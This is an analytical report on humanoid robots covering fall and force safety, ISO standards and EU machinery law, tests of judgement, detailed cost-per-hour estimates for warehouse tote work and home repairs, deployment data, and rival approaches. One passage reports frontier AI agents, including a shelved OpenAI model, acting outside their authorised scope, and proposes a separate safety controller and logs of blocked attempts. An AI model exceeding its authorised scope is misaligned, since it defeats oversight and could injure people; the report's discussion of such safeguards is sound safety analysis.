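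**Force limits** stop an arm from pressing too hard on a person it touches or traps. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, a page on an anonymous website, reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now includes the force and pressure limits from an earlier document on robots that work beside people. A tote robot can probably work within such limits. A repair robot may need more force to free a seized valve. It would then need a stronger mode, used only when nobody could get a hand in the way.

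**Controlled falls** are meant to limit harm, since the robot will sometimes fall. If it crouches until its centre of mass is at 0.45 metres, the remaining energy is about 310 joules. It can also tuck in its arms and turn away from people, if it detects the fall early enough and its joints still work. Padding may protect the robot but not someone underneath it, because stopping 310 joules over 5 centimetres takes an average force of 6,200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 630-kilogram object.

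**A wide wheeled base** removes most of the risk of falling, because it stays upright without power, but a robot with such a base can't climb ordinary stairs. Brooks expects humanoids to exchange their feet for wheels, at first two and later perhaps more. A robot that balances on two wheels side by side still falls when the power fails.

Wheels would make the tote robot safer on a level warehouse floor and would hardly limit its work. The repair robot may need legs to reach the third-floor flat, in which case its safety would depend on the other measures.

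### What the standards cover

Someone buying a humanoid in late 2026 can't get one certified to an international standard on falling, because no such standard is finished. BSI, the British standards body, says in its notice of a proposed new standard that existing ones cover industrial robots, driverless trucks and service robots, but none covers an industrial robot that has to balance itself.

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
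|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around the site | Published |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively | Published |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial sites | 2014 edition, under revision |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Homes and public places | Committee draft in June 2026 |

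The new standard is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers any robot that needs active control to balance and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and plan to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, told an industry conference that this schedule is fast for a standard.

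Even when finished, the document will apply only where the public is kept out or has restricted access, so it will cover the warehouse but not a tenant's flat. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, although a teleoperated humanoid can fall just as hard. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is still to come. The nearest equivalent for the flat is ISO 13482, but its revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still unpublished in April 2026. Most tenants have had no training with robots, and Prather (2025), in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, finds that existing standards overlook such people.

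### What European law requires

Standards are usually voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation will be binding from 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules. The rules that apply to a machine depend on when it goes on the market, so a supplier selling robots that winter has to know whether each one goes on the market before 20 January.

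The regulation's safety requirements (Council of the EU, 2023) are awkward for a two-legged robot, because a machine must be stable enough not to fall during use and losing power must not create a hazard. But if current technology can't meet an objective, the manufacturer has to get as close as possible. That probably allows a humanoid with a good risk assessment and perhaps a fence around it. The stopping rules are also flexible. A machine normally has to cut power to its actuators after stopping, but it may keep the power on for operational reasons if it monitors the stop. An emergency stop can also trigger protective movements, such as kneeling.

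Machines that travel autonomously must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and animals nearby, or both, depending on the risk. Where remote supervision is relevant, the supervisor must be able to see the working area and may only start the machine, stop it or move it to safety. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is off. Read literally, this rule could force a repair robot to stop whenever it lost its connection in a basement, even if its onboard model could finish the job.

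For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the control system must also prevent actions outside a defined task and movement space. This space is easy to define for a robot in a marked warehouse aisle, but much harder for one that enters a different flat every two hours. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. Manufacturers may therefore be unsure whether the term covers a model that no longer changes after training.

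In July 2026 the European Union moved the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards for AI exist under the regulation yet, although its general safety requirements still apply. In the meantime, manufacturers may use suitable standards under the AI Act.

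China is starting with some risks other than physical injury. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes a December proposal that would require humanoids to identify themselves as robots, protect data in private settings and avoid making users emotionally dependent. The privacy rules would matter to a tenant whose repair robot films every room, but they would not reduce the risk of the robot falling on someone.

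### Safety of judgement

A robot can pass every mechanical test and still melt a plastic table by putting a hot pan on it, even if its arm moves slowly, its grip is perfect and nobody is nearby. The robot has to infer that the pan is hot, which an ordinary camera image may not show. It also has to recognise the plastic, predict what heat will do to it and find somewhere else to put the pan. A written question about hot pans tests only whether a language model can predict what heat does to plastic.

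Knowing about a hazard also doesn't guarantee avoiding it. In Artificial Analysis's simulated test, seven of the nine language models broke a dish at least once despite the warning that it was fragile. The result doesn't show how much poor judgement contributed, because a model may have ignored the warning or may have tried to be careful and lost its grip. The count also doesn't give a failure rate per attempt.

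A buyer could test a robot's judgement with pairs of scenes that differ in one fact, such as whether the table where it might put a hot pan is plastic or stone. The robot passes a pair only if it uses the stone table and finds another place for the pan when the table is plastic. A robot that always uses the table gets half the scenes right but passes no pairs, and so does one that always refuses to use it. Having the robot commit to a plan before it moves would show whether a later breakage came from bad judgement or clumsy handling.

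A robot with human-level cognition could exceed its instructions in many more ways than a simple tote robot, because it can plan, use tools and solve unfamiliar problems. In 2026, frontier software agents acted outside their authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The same kind of model would direct a humanoid's body, where it could injure people, and an injury can't be undone the way many software errors can. One model may also run a whole fleet, so a single flaw could appear in many buildings at once.

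A simpler safety controller, separate from the model, should therefore enforce the limits on a robot's speed, force and working area. Engineers can check such a controller much more thoroughly than the model. Mantis certified its arm's safety functions to Performance Level d, which under ISO 13849 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Showing the same for a neural network by testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, according to the 3/n rule. A hundred robots running day and night would need more than three years to complete the test, and any significant change to the model could mean starting again.

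A separate controller can stop an arm from entering a forbidden space, but it can't detect every bad decision, such as cutting the wrong pipe, which takes about the same force as cutting the right one. For actions like that, the robot still needs a person's approval or a long record of good decisions.

### Evidence to require before removing the fence

The most important number is how often the robot falls, including falls that hurt nobody. Suppose a warehouse has 20 robots that each run 2,400 hours a year and fall once every 500 hours. Together they fall 96 times a year. If 5% of falls happen close enough to hit someone, about five a year endanger a person. Reducing this to one dangerous fall in ten years would require each robot to fall no more than once every 24,000 hours on average.

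Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take 72,000 robot-hours without a fall, which is a year and a half of work for the whole fleet behind its fence. Figure reported just over 1,250 hours from its robot at BMW, so a single pilot of that size is far too short. The buyer could accept a higher fall rate if people rarely came near the robots, and keeping people away may be cheaper than improving the balance controller.

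Running the robot for a long time won't reveal every rare fault, so the supplier should also cause some deliberately. The buyer should watch someone cut the main power or disconnect the network while the robot is mid-step with a full tote. Testers should record where the robot and the tote land, and how long the robot takes to reach a safe position. They should also measure the force its arms exert on an instrumented dummy at the speed and load the job requires, because a slow demonstration with empty hands reveals little about the force in normal work.

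An independent laboratory should test whether the robot detects people who are crouching, partly hidden or approaching from behind. The certificate should name the exact robot and the conditions in which it will work. Certifying an arm on a fixed base does not show that the same arm is safe on legs, and a certificate for a fenced site does not cover an open aisle.

To assess the robot's judgement, the buyer needs results from paired scenes and a log of every attempt to leave the permitted task or area, including those the safety controller blocked. If a robot hurt no one only because the controller stopped it 50 times, the controller works well but the model is still worrying. All these results should come from the software version the buyer will receive, and the contract should require new tests after a major update.

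The warehouse can then remove the fence in stages, starting with one aisle at reduced speed. The repair company can't phase the robot in this way, because the tenant may be in the flat from the first visit. It can ask the tenant to stay in another room and send a technician with the robot, but it then has to pay the technician for every visit.

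## Working out the cost of an hour of robot work

Sending a technician with the repair robot on every visit costs the landlord nearly as much as sending a repairer, even before paying for the robot. Even a robot that works alone needs parts, repairs, computing and some human help. To compare it with a worker, a buyer has to combine these expenses into the cost of getting an hour of a person's work done.

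### The formula

The buyer adds up what the robot costs for each hour it works, then adjusts for its speed:

hourly cost = (purchase + installation + maintenance + energy + computing + supervision) / relative throughput

The buyer pays for purchase and installation once, so those costs are spread over the robot's working life:

purchase per hour = price / (years of life × scheduled hours a year × utilisation)

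Utilisation is the share of scheduled time in which the robot is working rather than charging, cooling or under repair. Maintenance is a yearly cost, so the buyer divides it by the hours the robot works in a year.

Relative throughput is the robot's output per working hour divided by a person's at the same task. A robot that works at half a person's speed needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so it uses twice as much of everything, including supervision.

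Suppliers don't always measure speed this way. If a supplier says its robot does half as much work as a person over a whole shift, that comparison already includes charging time. A buyer who also applies the utilisation figure would count that time twice.

### An hour of moving totes

For the tote job, suppose a warehouse buys a Unitree G1 for $27,300. Knuhtsen and colleagues assume that the robot has no resale value and needs a service contract costing 15% of its price each year. They call the 15% cautious because service contracts for industrial equipment typically cost 5% to 10%. As in the earlier estimate of wear, the robot lasts two years and has 60% utilisation, so it works 2,400 of its 4,000 scheduled hours each year. The purchase then costs $5.69 per working hour and maintenance costs $1.71, for a total of about $7.40. The table shows the full calculation, including the other terms,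 for this robot and for a $100,000 one.

| Cost per working hour | $27,300 robot | $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $5.69 | $20.83 |
| Maintenance | $1.71 | $6.25 |
| Installation, $15,000 | $3.13 | $3.13 |
| Energy, 500 watts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Computing | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Supervision, 12 working robots per person at $30 an hour | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | $13.48 | $33.16 |

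The installation cost is what Agility spends to deliver and install one Digit, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the company's stock-market filing. Per hour of work, installation costs more than half as much as buying the G1, and a cheaper robot would not reduce that cost. The warehouse could spread some of it over a longer period if the next robot can use the same software connections and floor markings.

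Computing costs about 20 cents an hour for a share of a warehouse server and 20 cents for occasional questions to a large model. The supervisor looks after 12 robots working at once, which at 60% utilisation means about 20 on the site. The table leaves out interest, which would add about 70 cents an hour to the cost of the cheaper robot at 12% a year, the rate Sankar assumes for loans to Agility.

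At $13.48 per working hour, the G1 costs less than a $30-an-hour worker if it works at more than 45% of the worker's speed. Sankar estimates that American warehouse labour costs about $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits or an agency's markup. At $24, the G1 would have to reach 56%. The $100,000 robot costs more than the worker even at full human speed.

A robot's relative throughput also depends on how much time a person doing the same job would spend waiting for work. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that a person who transfers totes from mobile robots to a conveyor spends part of the shift waiting for more to arrive. They consider Digit fast enough for this job at the 66 totes an hour it moved in a conference demonstration. If only 66 totes arrived each hour, a person who could move 150 would also move 66, so Digit's relative throughput would be 100%. It would be 44% at a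 pallet stacked with totes, where the person would not have to wait.

But a person can do other work while waiting, such as labeling boxes or clearing a jam. On the blog General Robots, Benjie Holson recalls interviewing a night security guard when his company was considering robots for the work. The guard also checked that doors were locked, turned off lights and unplugged the coffee machine. Holson estimates that robots lose at least 15% of their time because they can't switch to other tasks as people do.

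### Speed, life and supervision

If the G1 works at half a person's speed, it costs about $27 to have it do what a person does in an hour. The table shows how that cost changes when one input is changed at a time.

| Input | Worse case | Better case |
|---|---|---|
| Relative throughput | 30%: $45 | 100%: $13 |
| Working life | One year: $45 | Four years: $18 |
| Supervision | One operator per robot: $82 | 50 robots per person: $23 |

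Supervision can raise the cost far more than any other factor, because a slow robot needs its operator for longer. If the robot works at half human speed, a full-time operator costs $60 for every hour of human work it replaces. But once one person can supervise 12 robots, speed matters most. Doubling the robot's speed would then save about $13.50, doubling its life about $9, and doubling the number of robots per supervisor only $2.50.

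A developer whose robots still need constant help should therefore work on autonomy first. After that, making the arms faster is worth more than further improving the supervision ratio, as long as the extra speed doesn't cause more dropped totes or require a wider safety zone.

### Why published estimates disagree

Three published estimates for general physical work range from less than $1 an hour to more than a worker's wage. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that a G1 moving totes already costs less than a $30-an-hour worker, even if a person controls it all the time. The robot uses $7.40 of that $30, leaving at most $22.60 per working hour for the operator and everything else. If the operator has to wait while the robot cools, the operator's wage can't exceed about $13.50 an hour. The result therefore depends on operators who are low-paid or can switch to another robot during each break.

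Holson's estimate, from around 2024, is $26,000 a year. It consists of:

- $20,000 for the hardware, from a $60,000 robot that lasts three years.
- $4,000 for two breakdowns a year, including repairs, shipping and lost work.
- $1,000 for a remote supervisor who costs $50,000 a year and looks after 50 robots.
- $1,000 for a tenth of the time of someone on site, whose $200,000 cost is shared by 20 robots.

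A worker on the same schedule costs about $75,000, much more than the robot. Holson subtracts 15% from that figure because the robot is inflexible and divides the result by three because robots are slow. This makes the robot's work worth about $21,000, which is $5,000 less than the robot costs. In the formula's terms, the robot costs $12.25 per productive hour and about $37 for the amount of work a human does in an hour.

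Todd expects the cost to fall below $1 an hour eventually. He assumes a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years, so the hardware costs about 38 cents an hour. Annual maintenance at a third of the purchase price adds about the same, and electricity adds 3 cents. At the rate of improvement he uses, the cost of the AI falls from $10 an hour to about 1 cent within six years.

| | Knuhtsen and colleagues | General Robots | Todd |
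|---|---|---|---|
| Price of robot | $27,300 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Working hours over its life | 4,800 | About 6,400 | About 26,300 |
| Robot and repairs, per working hour | $7.40 | $11.30 | $0.76 |
| Human help | Full-time operator | $0.94 an hour | None |
| Speed compared with a person | Fast enough for the line | One third | Equal |
| Cost of an hour of human work | Under $30 | About $37 | About $0.80 |

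The robots and their repairs cost between $0.76 and $11.30 an hour, well below a $30 wage. The results differ because of the assumptions about how fast the robot works and how much help it needs. If Todd's robot needed a full-time operator at $20 an hour, it would cost about $21 an hour. If it also worked at a third of a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $62. Todd says he is considering robots that can truly substitute for people, and that demand would be lower if they performed badly.

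Holson's estimate of hardware cost is more out of date than his estimate of speed. He thought it would be nearly impossible to get a humanoid's cost down to $30,000, but the G1 now sells for less than that. At the G1's price, his calculation implies that a robot working at a third of human speed would do an hour's worth of human work for about $21, or $28 if it lasts two years instead of three. That could beat a $30 hourly wage, provided that one person can supervise 50 robots and the job suits the G1's weak arms.

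### What deployments show about speed

Companies running humanoids have published some of the formula's inputs. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 parts during its 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres.

Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, calculates that this is just under 72 parts an hour, or about one every 50 seconds. Each cycle involved three parts, so the robot averaged about 150 seconds a cycle, compared with the required 84 seconds. Its running time may include early tests or waiting for the production line, which could explain part of the gap.

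Figure gives targets of more than 99% accuracy per shift and no human interventions, but not its results for either. It also doesn't give a worker's speed at the same station or the cost of repairs, though it names the forearm as the part that failed most often. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part, so each ran for about 625 hours if the 1,250 hours is a combined total.

BMW has since tried Figure's robots on a different job, moving components from containers into trolleys. In August 2026, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quoted BMW's logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, who said "they're still slower than humans" and added that development was moving quickly. The article gives no measured speed.

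UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said that the company's Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTech has little reason to understate its robot's performance, so 50% is probably not too low. If a Walker S2 cost as much to run as the G1 in the example, having it do the work a person does in an hour would cost $27 to $45.

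MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that UBTech aims for 80% by 2027, which would cut the cost to about $17. The published figures do not show how often people help the robots, or whether the 30% to 50% accounts for time spent changing batteries. Tam also said that manufacturers were racing to order the robots to avoid falling behind competitors. Orders placed for that reason are weak evidence that the robots save money.

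The clearest comparison with a person comes from Leju's Kuavo humanoids at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese car-parts maker. City News Service reports that a Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, so the robot works at 38% to 43% of the worker's speed. At Kuavo's average price of about $45,000, and assuming the G1's lifespan, maintenance and working hours, the robot and its repairs alone would cost about $31 for each hour of human work, which is generally well above Chinese factory wages.

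The robots would also have to work far more than they did in their first year, when they averaged fewer than 100 hours each. At 100 hours a year for two years, the purchase price alone comes to more than $220 per working hour. That is normal for a trial, but the hourly cost of a full-time robot doesn't apply to a trial.

City News Service gives Kuavo a success rate above 98%, while Leitech (2026), reporting from a Shanghai trade show in July, gives 94.3% for the same factory. They may have used different periods or definitions. At about 96 parts an hour, 98% means about two failures an hour and 94.3% means between five and six. If each failure took two minutes of a person's time, one person could serve at most 15 robots in the first case and five in the second. Neither report shows how many failures the robots fixed themselves, or what human help and repairs cost.

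Leitech also reports that Leju's robots unloaded cartons in a warehouse for eight hours, averaging 28 seconds a carton with a 95.8% success rate. That is about 129 cartons an hour, nearly twice as many items as Digit moved in its demonstration. But a buyer can't calculate the robots' throughput relative to a worker's without knowing how long a worker takes to unload the same cartons.

A few robots may already be faster than people at very narrow tasks. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog, reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, and that it cut the time for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. If the 18 seconds was a person's time, the robot's relative throughput was 140%. By the 3/n rule, the trial gives 95% confidence in a failure rate below about 0.13%, but only under that day's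 conditions, not after a year of wear.

### Agility's tote work

Digit does the same work at GXO as the robot in the tote example, so its results there should be the best check on the calculation. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility's slides list three robots at GXO and about 98% accuracy "while on-task". But nobody has published totes per robot-hour, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person.

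At 66 totes an hour, the published total of 100,000 totes represents roughly 1,500 robot-hours. GXO signed its commercial contract in June 2024 and announced the total in October 2026. If three robots were there throughout, each worked about four hours a week, or about eight if they moved 33 totes an hour. GXO may have had fewer robots at first, but the total still suggests light use compared with the 46 hours a week in the example.

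Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours, but Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) notes that these cover all of Agility's customer programmes. GXO's announcement of two more sites gave no operating cost, payback time or labour saving. According to Nexithon Technologies, which cites Forbes, GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said that the company had not yet achieved a return on its humanoids and expected one to be a couple of years away, so the new sites are not evidence that the robots already pay for themselves.

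Agility's prices for its next model, Digit 5, are public because the company had to file accounts before joining the stock market. According to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), a customer can rent the robot for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, with software and maintenance included. Buying it costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes, renting averages about $107,000 a year and buying about $80,000.

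The hourly cost depends mainly on how long the robot works each day. Agility says its new robot runs for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge and can work more than 20 hours a day (Clubic, *Agility dévoile Digit 5*). The table uses those figures and leaves out the cost of energy and supervision.

| Schedule | Working hours a year | Rented, per hour | Bought, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 1,820 | $59 | $44 |
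| Two shifts | 3,640 | $29 | $22 |
| 20 hours every day | 7,300 | $15 | $11 |

On two shifts, a rented Digit that works as fast as a person costs about as much as a $30-an-hour worker. Sankar also concludes that the robot needs about two shifts to match the cost of warehouse labour. At half a person's speed, the rented robot would cost $59 to do the work a person does in an hour if it ran for two shifts. That would fall to about $29 if it ran for 20 hours a day, but few warehouses have enough totes arriving overnight to keep it busy that long.

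Faster charging lowers the hourly cost substantially. If Digit 5 charged as slowly as the current Digit 4, two-shift rental would cost $40 an hour instead of $29.

Buying looks cheaper, but the buyer bears the risk that the robot wears out early. If Agility replaced worn-out rental robots at no extra charge, renting would cost less whenever a robot lasted under about three years. The five-year life is an assumption. Agility reduced the book value of its equipment, mostly robots already with customers, by $2.8 million in 2025. Sankar suspects that older robots were retired early, though the filing does not specify which equipment lost value.

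Prices may have room to fall. Sankar puts Agility's own cost at $240,000 per robot over five years, or about $13 per working hour on two shifts. That estimate assumes the parts cost $150,000. Agility hadn't yet brought its costs that low in 2025, since its production and deployment costs that year were 2.5 times its sales.

One customer has ordered 1,000 robots for three years at more than $300 million, though GeekWire notes that the order depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. That is about $100,000 per robot per year, close to the advertised rent. However, as the robots go into service, the customer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares at a set price. The customer's true cost is therefore lower than the rent, so the order is weaker evidence that an ordinary warehouse would pay the full price.

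### The same calculation for repairs

The repair job needs a slightly different calculation, because some costs depend on the number of visits instead of the hours worked. A driver has to bring the robot to the flat whether it works there for one hour or five. The table therefore shows the cost of a whole visit, on the assumption that the robot takes two hours to do a job that takes a person one, and that it works 1,250 hours a year in tenants' homes.

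| Part of a two-hour visit | Cost | Assumption | What nobody yet knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $80 | $100,000 robot, two-year life | Price and life of a robot that can do the job |
| Maintenance | $24 | 15% of the price each year | How quickly repair work wears out its hands |
| Training and testing | $12 | $15,000 over the robot's life | How much preparation new buildings require |
| Computing | $29 | A question to a large model every ten seconds | How capable the model must be |
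| Remote help | $10 | Ten minutes an hour at $30 | How often the robot gets stuck |
| Transport | $30 | One hour of a driver's time | Whether a driver can serve several robots |
| Follow-up by a person | $4.50 | One visit in ten, 90 minutes each | How many repairs the robot can finish |
| Water damage | $2 | One $2,000 flood in 1,000 visits | The real flood rate |
| Total | About $191 | | |

Electricity adds about 10 cents. If a human repairer costs $50 an hour, including the van, and spends an hour travelling for each hour of work, the same job costs $100. On these assumptions, the robot costs nearly twice as much. Even if the robot and its maintenance were free, the visit would cost $87.

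Some of the other costs could fall. If one driver delivered three robots on a round, transport might cost $10 a visit instead of $30. Lower token prices for images and notes could save another $20. Together, these savings would cut the cost to about $152, still 50% more than the repairer's.

The assumed speed could easily be too high. Holson timed robots at about a tenth of human speed on fiddly tasks. In one video, a robot took 45 seconds to put a shirt on a hanger, which he thought a person could do in under three seconds. If half of a one-hour repair were that fiddly and the robot worked at human speed on the rest, the repair would take five and a half hours and the visit would cost about $460. The robot would also finish fewer jobs in a year, so the landlord would need more robots to serve the same number of tenants.

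Working at full human speed, the $100,000 robot would cost about $114 a visit. A $27,300 robot working at that speed would cost about $76 a visit, but no robot at that price has the strength and hands the work requires.

Early visits would cost more if, for safety, a technician drove the robot to the flat and stayed with it. This would replace the separate driver, the remote help and the follow-up visits, but three hours of the technician's time would cost $90, raising the total to about $237. During those visits, the technician should time the diagnosis and the physical repair separately. A slow diagnosis may need only a faster model or a better connection, but slow physical work would keep the whole robot in the flat at nearly $80 an hour.

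## Comparing the humanoid with other ways to get the work done

A humanoid robot that costs $191 competes with a repairer who charges $100 for a visit, as well as with software, less skilled people, simpler machines and robots on wheels, each of which can do part of the repair job. These alternatives also compete with the humanoid in the warehouse, where the work is easier to mechanise.

### Five routes

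Software alone is the cheapest option wherever it works. It can't move the totes, but it can sometimes save a repair visit. Suppose finding a fault and fitting the part normally take two visits at $100 each. A 20-minute video call with the tenant uses about $5 of tokens, at the earlier rate of one question every ten seconds. If the software identifies the right fault 70% of the time, the repairer can bring the right part on the first visit, and the average repair costs $135, including the call, instead of $200. The call covers its cost if the diagnosis is right at least one time in 20.

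A person directed by an AI can also do the work that needs hands. The worker wears a camera and an earpiece, and the AI explains what to inspect, turn or replace. The warehouse would gain almost nothing from this, because moving totes takes little instruction, but the landlord could save a lot if a caretaker already works in the building. A caretaker who costs $30 an hour and takes 90 minutes to do a one-hour repair costs $45. Constant advice from a large model adds about $22, bringing the total to $67. If the worker instead costs $35 an hour with a van and has to travel for an hour, the total is $109, more than the repairer charges.

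The AI can't feel the valve through a camera, so the caretaker still has to judge when to stop pushing. The law may also reserve some work, such as repairs to gas boilers, for licensed people.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robots and self-driving cars, discuss an extreme version of this arrangement in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* In their scenario, an AI makes all the important decisions in a society, and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee hopes people would refuse to live that way. A caretaker who asks for help with a boiler is in a much better position, though an employer could use the same camera to watch the caretaker all day.

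The warehouse could instead install a special-purpose machine to transfer the totes and rebuild the conveyors around it. Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey quoted in Jacobs's *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, estimates that the machine itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots. The other $80 goes mainly toward protecting people from fast, heavy equipment.

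At that ratio, a project built around a $40,000 transfer machine costs $200,000, or $5.26 per working hour over ten years of two-shift work at 95% utilisation. Maintenance at 10% of the machine's price, electricity and a share of a technician's time bring the total to about $8.40 an hour, even if the machine is no faster than a person. No comparable machine can repair radiators in unfamiliar buildings, but the landlord could make later faults easier to find and fix by fitting accessible valves and temperature sensors during a refurbishment.

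A wheeled robot with arms needs fewer changes to the site. Suppose one costs $50,000, nearly twice as much as the G1. It can carry bigger motors and a bigger battery because no legs have to lift them. It might therefore work for 80% of its scheduled hours instead of the G1's 60%, and at 60% of human speed instead of 50%. If its other costs and its two-year life match the G1's, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $26, compared with $27 for the G1. To do repairs, it needs the same hands and AI model as the humanoid, so a visit would cost about as much, but it could not reach a third-floor flat in a building without a lift.

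The table adds the humanoid with human-level cognition. Its costs come from the earlier examples, and the set-up times are rough guesses.

| Route | Totes: cost of an hour of human work | Repair | Range of tasks | Set-up time | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Cannot move them | Saves about $65 on a two-visit repair | Anything that goes through a screen | Days | For all physical work |
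| AI-directed person | $30, with little gain | $67 for a caretaker, $109 with travel | Most manual work | Days to weeks | One for each job |
| Special-purpose machine and rebuilt site | $8.40 | Only by changing the buildings | One task | Months to years | A technician, and someone for the exceptions |
| Wheeled robot with arms | $26 | About $190, without stairs | Varied objects on level floors | Weeks to months | A shared supervisor |
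| Humanoid | $27 | $191 | In theory, most jobs people do | Weeks to months, longer near people | A shared supervisor, and at first a technician on each repair |

For totes, the special-purpose machine is easily the best option as long as the work stays the same. For repairs, the landlord would do best to use software to find the fault and a caretaker or repairer to fix it.

### The case for human shape

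A humanoid's main advantage is that the owner may not have to rebuild much of the workplace. If a $20,000 arm needs $80,000 of fencing and engineering, a $60,000 humanoid that needs $20,000 of preparation is $20,000 cheaper overall. Halving the price of the arm would save only $10,000. Such savings on preparation seem possible, since Agility's deployment fee is about a tenth of the price of its Digit humanoid.

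However, that fee may not include changes the customer makes to the site, and a humanoid that has to stay behind a fence loses part of its advantage. Jacobs notes that humanoids could in theory need fewer safeguards because they weigh less than industrial machines. Tesla's Optimus weighs 125 pounds (about 57 kilograms), which is still enough to hurt someone if it falls on them.

A second advantage is that one design can do many jobs, so its development cost can be spread over more robots. A development cost of $1 billion adds $100,000 to each machine if it is spread over 10,000 special-purpose machines, but only $1,000 to each robot if it is spread over a million humanoids. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect in image-analysis software, where the range of tasks worth automating grows sharply when many companies share one system.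 An owner can also move a humanoid to another job when the first one ends, whereas a machine built to transfer one kind of tote may have little value elsewhere.

A human shape also makes it easier for a robot to learn from videos of people. Such videos made a large difference in Figure's test in 30 homes. A robot with three long arms and suction cups would probably learn less from the same videos, because it would have to work out an equivalent for each human movement.

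A robot's human shape brings some of its value only when the robot can do the last few jobs on a site. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026), whose authors have ties to LeTau Robotics, points out that a factory that automates 70% of its tasks still needs break rooms, parking, comfortable heating and shift schedules for the people who do the rest. Automating the remaining tasks could therefore save more than the wages. Those tasks are often awkward ones that nobody has found worth designing a special machine for.

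### The case against human shape

Most of these advantages come from arms and hands, so they don't justify legs. Parcel sorting is a good example. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* describes 45 "humanoid" robots that pick up small parcels, turn them over, scan them and put them on a feed line at a China Post centre in Hangzhou. Their maker, Robotera, says they work beside the existing sorting machines and required no changes to the line. But Futurism's *Gone Postal* describes the same model, the M7, as basically a torso on a stand. Humanoid.Guide explains that a fixed or wheeled base makes the robot steadier and reduces maintenance.

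The parcel figures also give a rough comparison of speed:

| Machine | Parcels an hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| M7, as designed | 1,200 each | Robotera's specification |
| M7 in Hangzhou | Over 1,500 each | Robotera's figure after less than three months of use |
| Purpose-built arm | 1,816 | One livestreamed demonstration |

The arm's figure comes from its maker, X Square Robot (2026), which designed it to feed parcels from messy piles onto a sorting line. The arm was about 21% faster than the M7s in Hangzhou, though the parcels may have differed and a demonstration is easier than weeks of work. The comparison suggests that a human-shaped upper body can be quick if it stays in place and the work is brought to it.

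X Square Robot reports accuracy of over 98%, which could still mean up to 36 errors an hour. If each took a person two minutes to correct, one arm would need more than one full-time helper. The system therefore makes sense only if most errors can be fixed with little human labour, for example by sending the parcel round again.

Flexibility may be worth little at a large sorting centre, because the owner has enough identical work to afford designing a machine for it. Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) reports that China Post's centre in Guangzhou handles about 6.5 million items a day. At the Hangzhou rate, feeding each item onto a line once would take about 180 robots working around the clock.

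Lee's main objection to humanoids is that a simpler robot can often do 90% of a task if a person puts the parts beside it. In the tote example, if a machine did 90% of the work at $8.40 an hour and a person did the rest at $30 an hour, an hour's worth of work would cost $10.56. That is less than the $13.48 a G1 would cost even at full human speed.

The calculation works only if the person has other things to do. One worker can stay busy moving between ten such machines in a warehouse, but somebody has to travel to a machine in a tenant's flat for a few minutes' work. Lee's examples of jobs that will continue to need people, such as climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces, are also scattered across many sites. A humanoid that could do the whole job would be most valuable in these places, but they are also among the hardest for it to work in.

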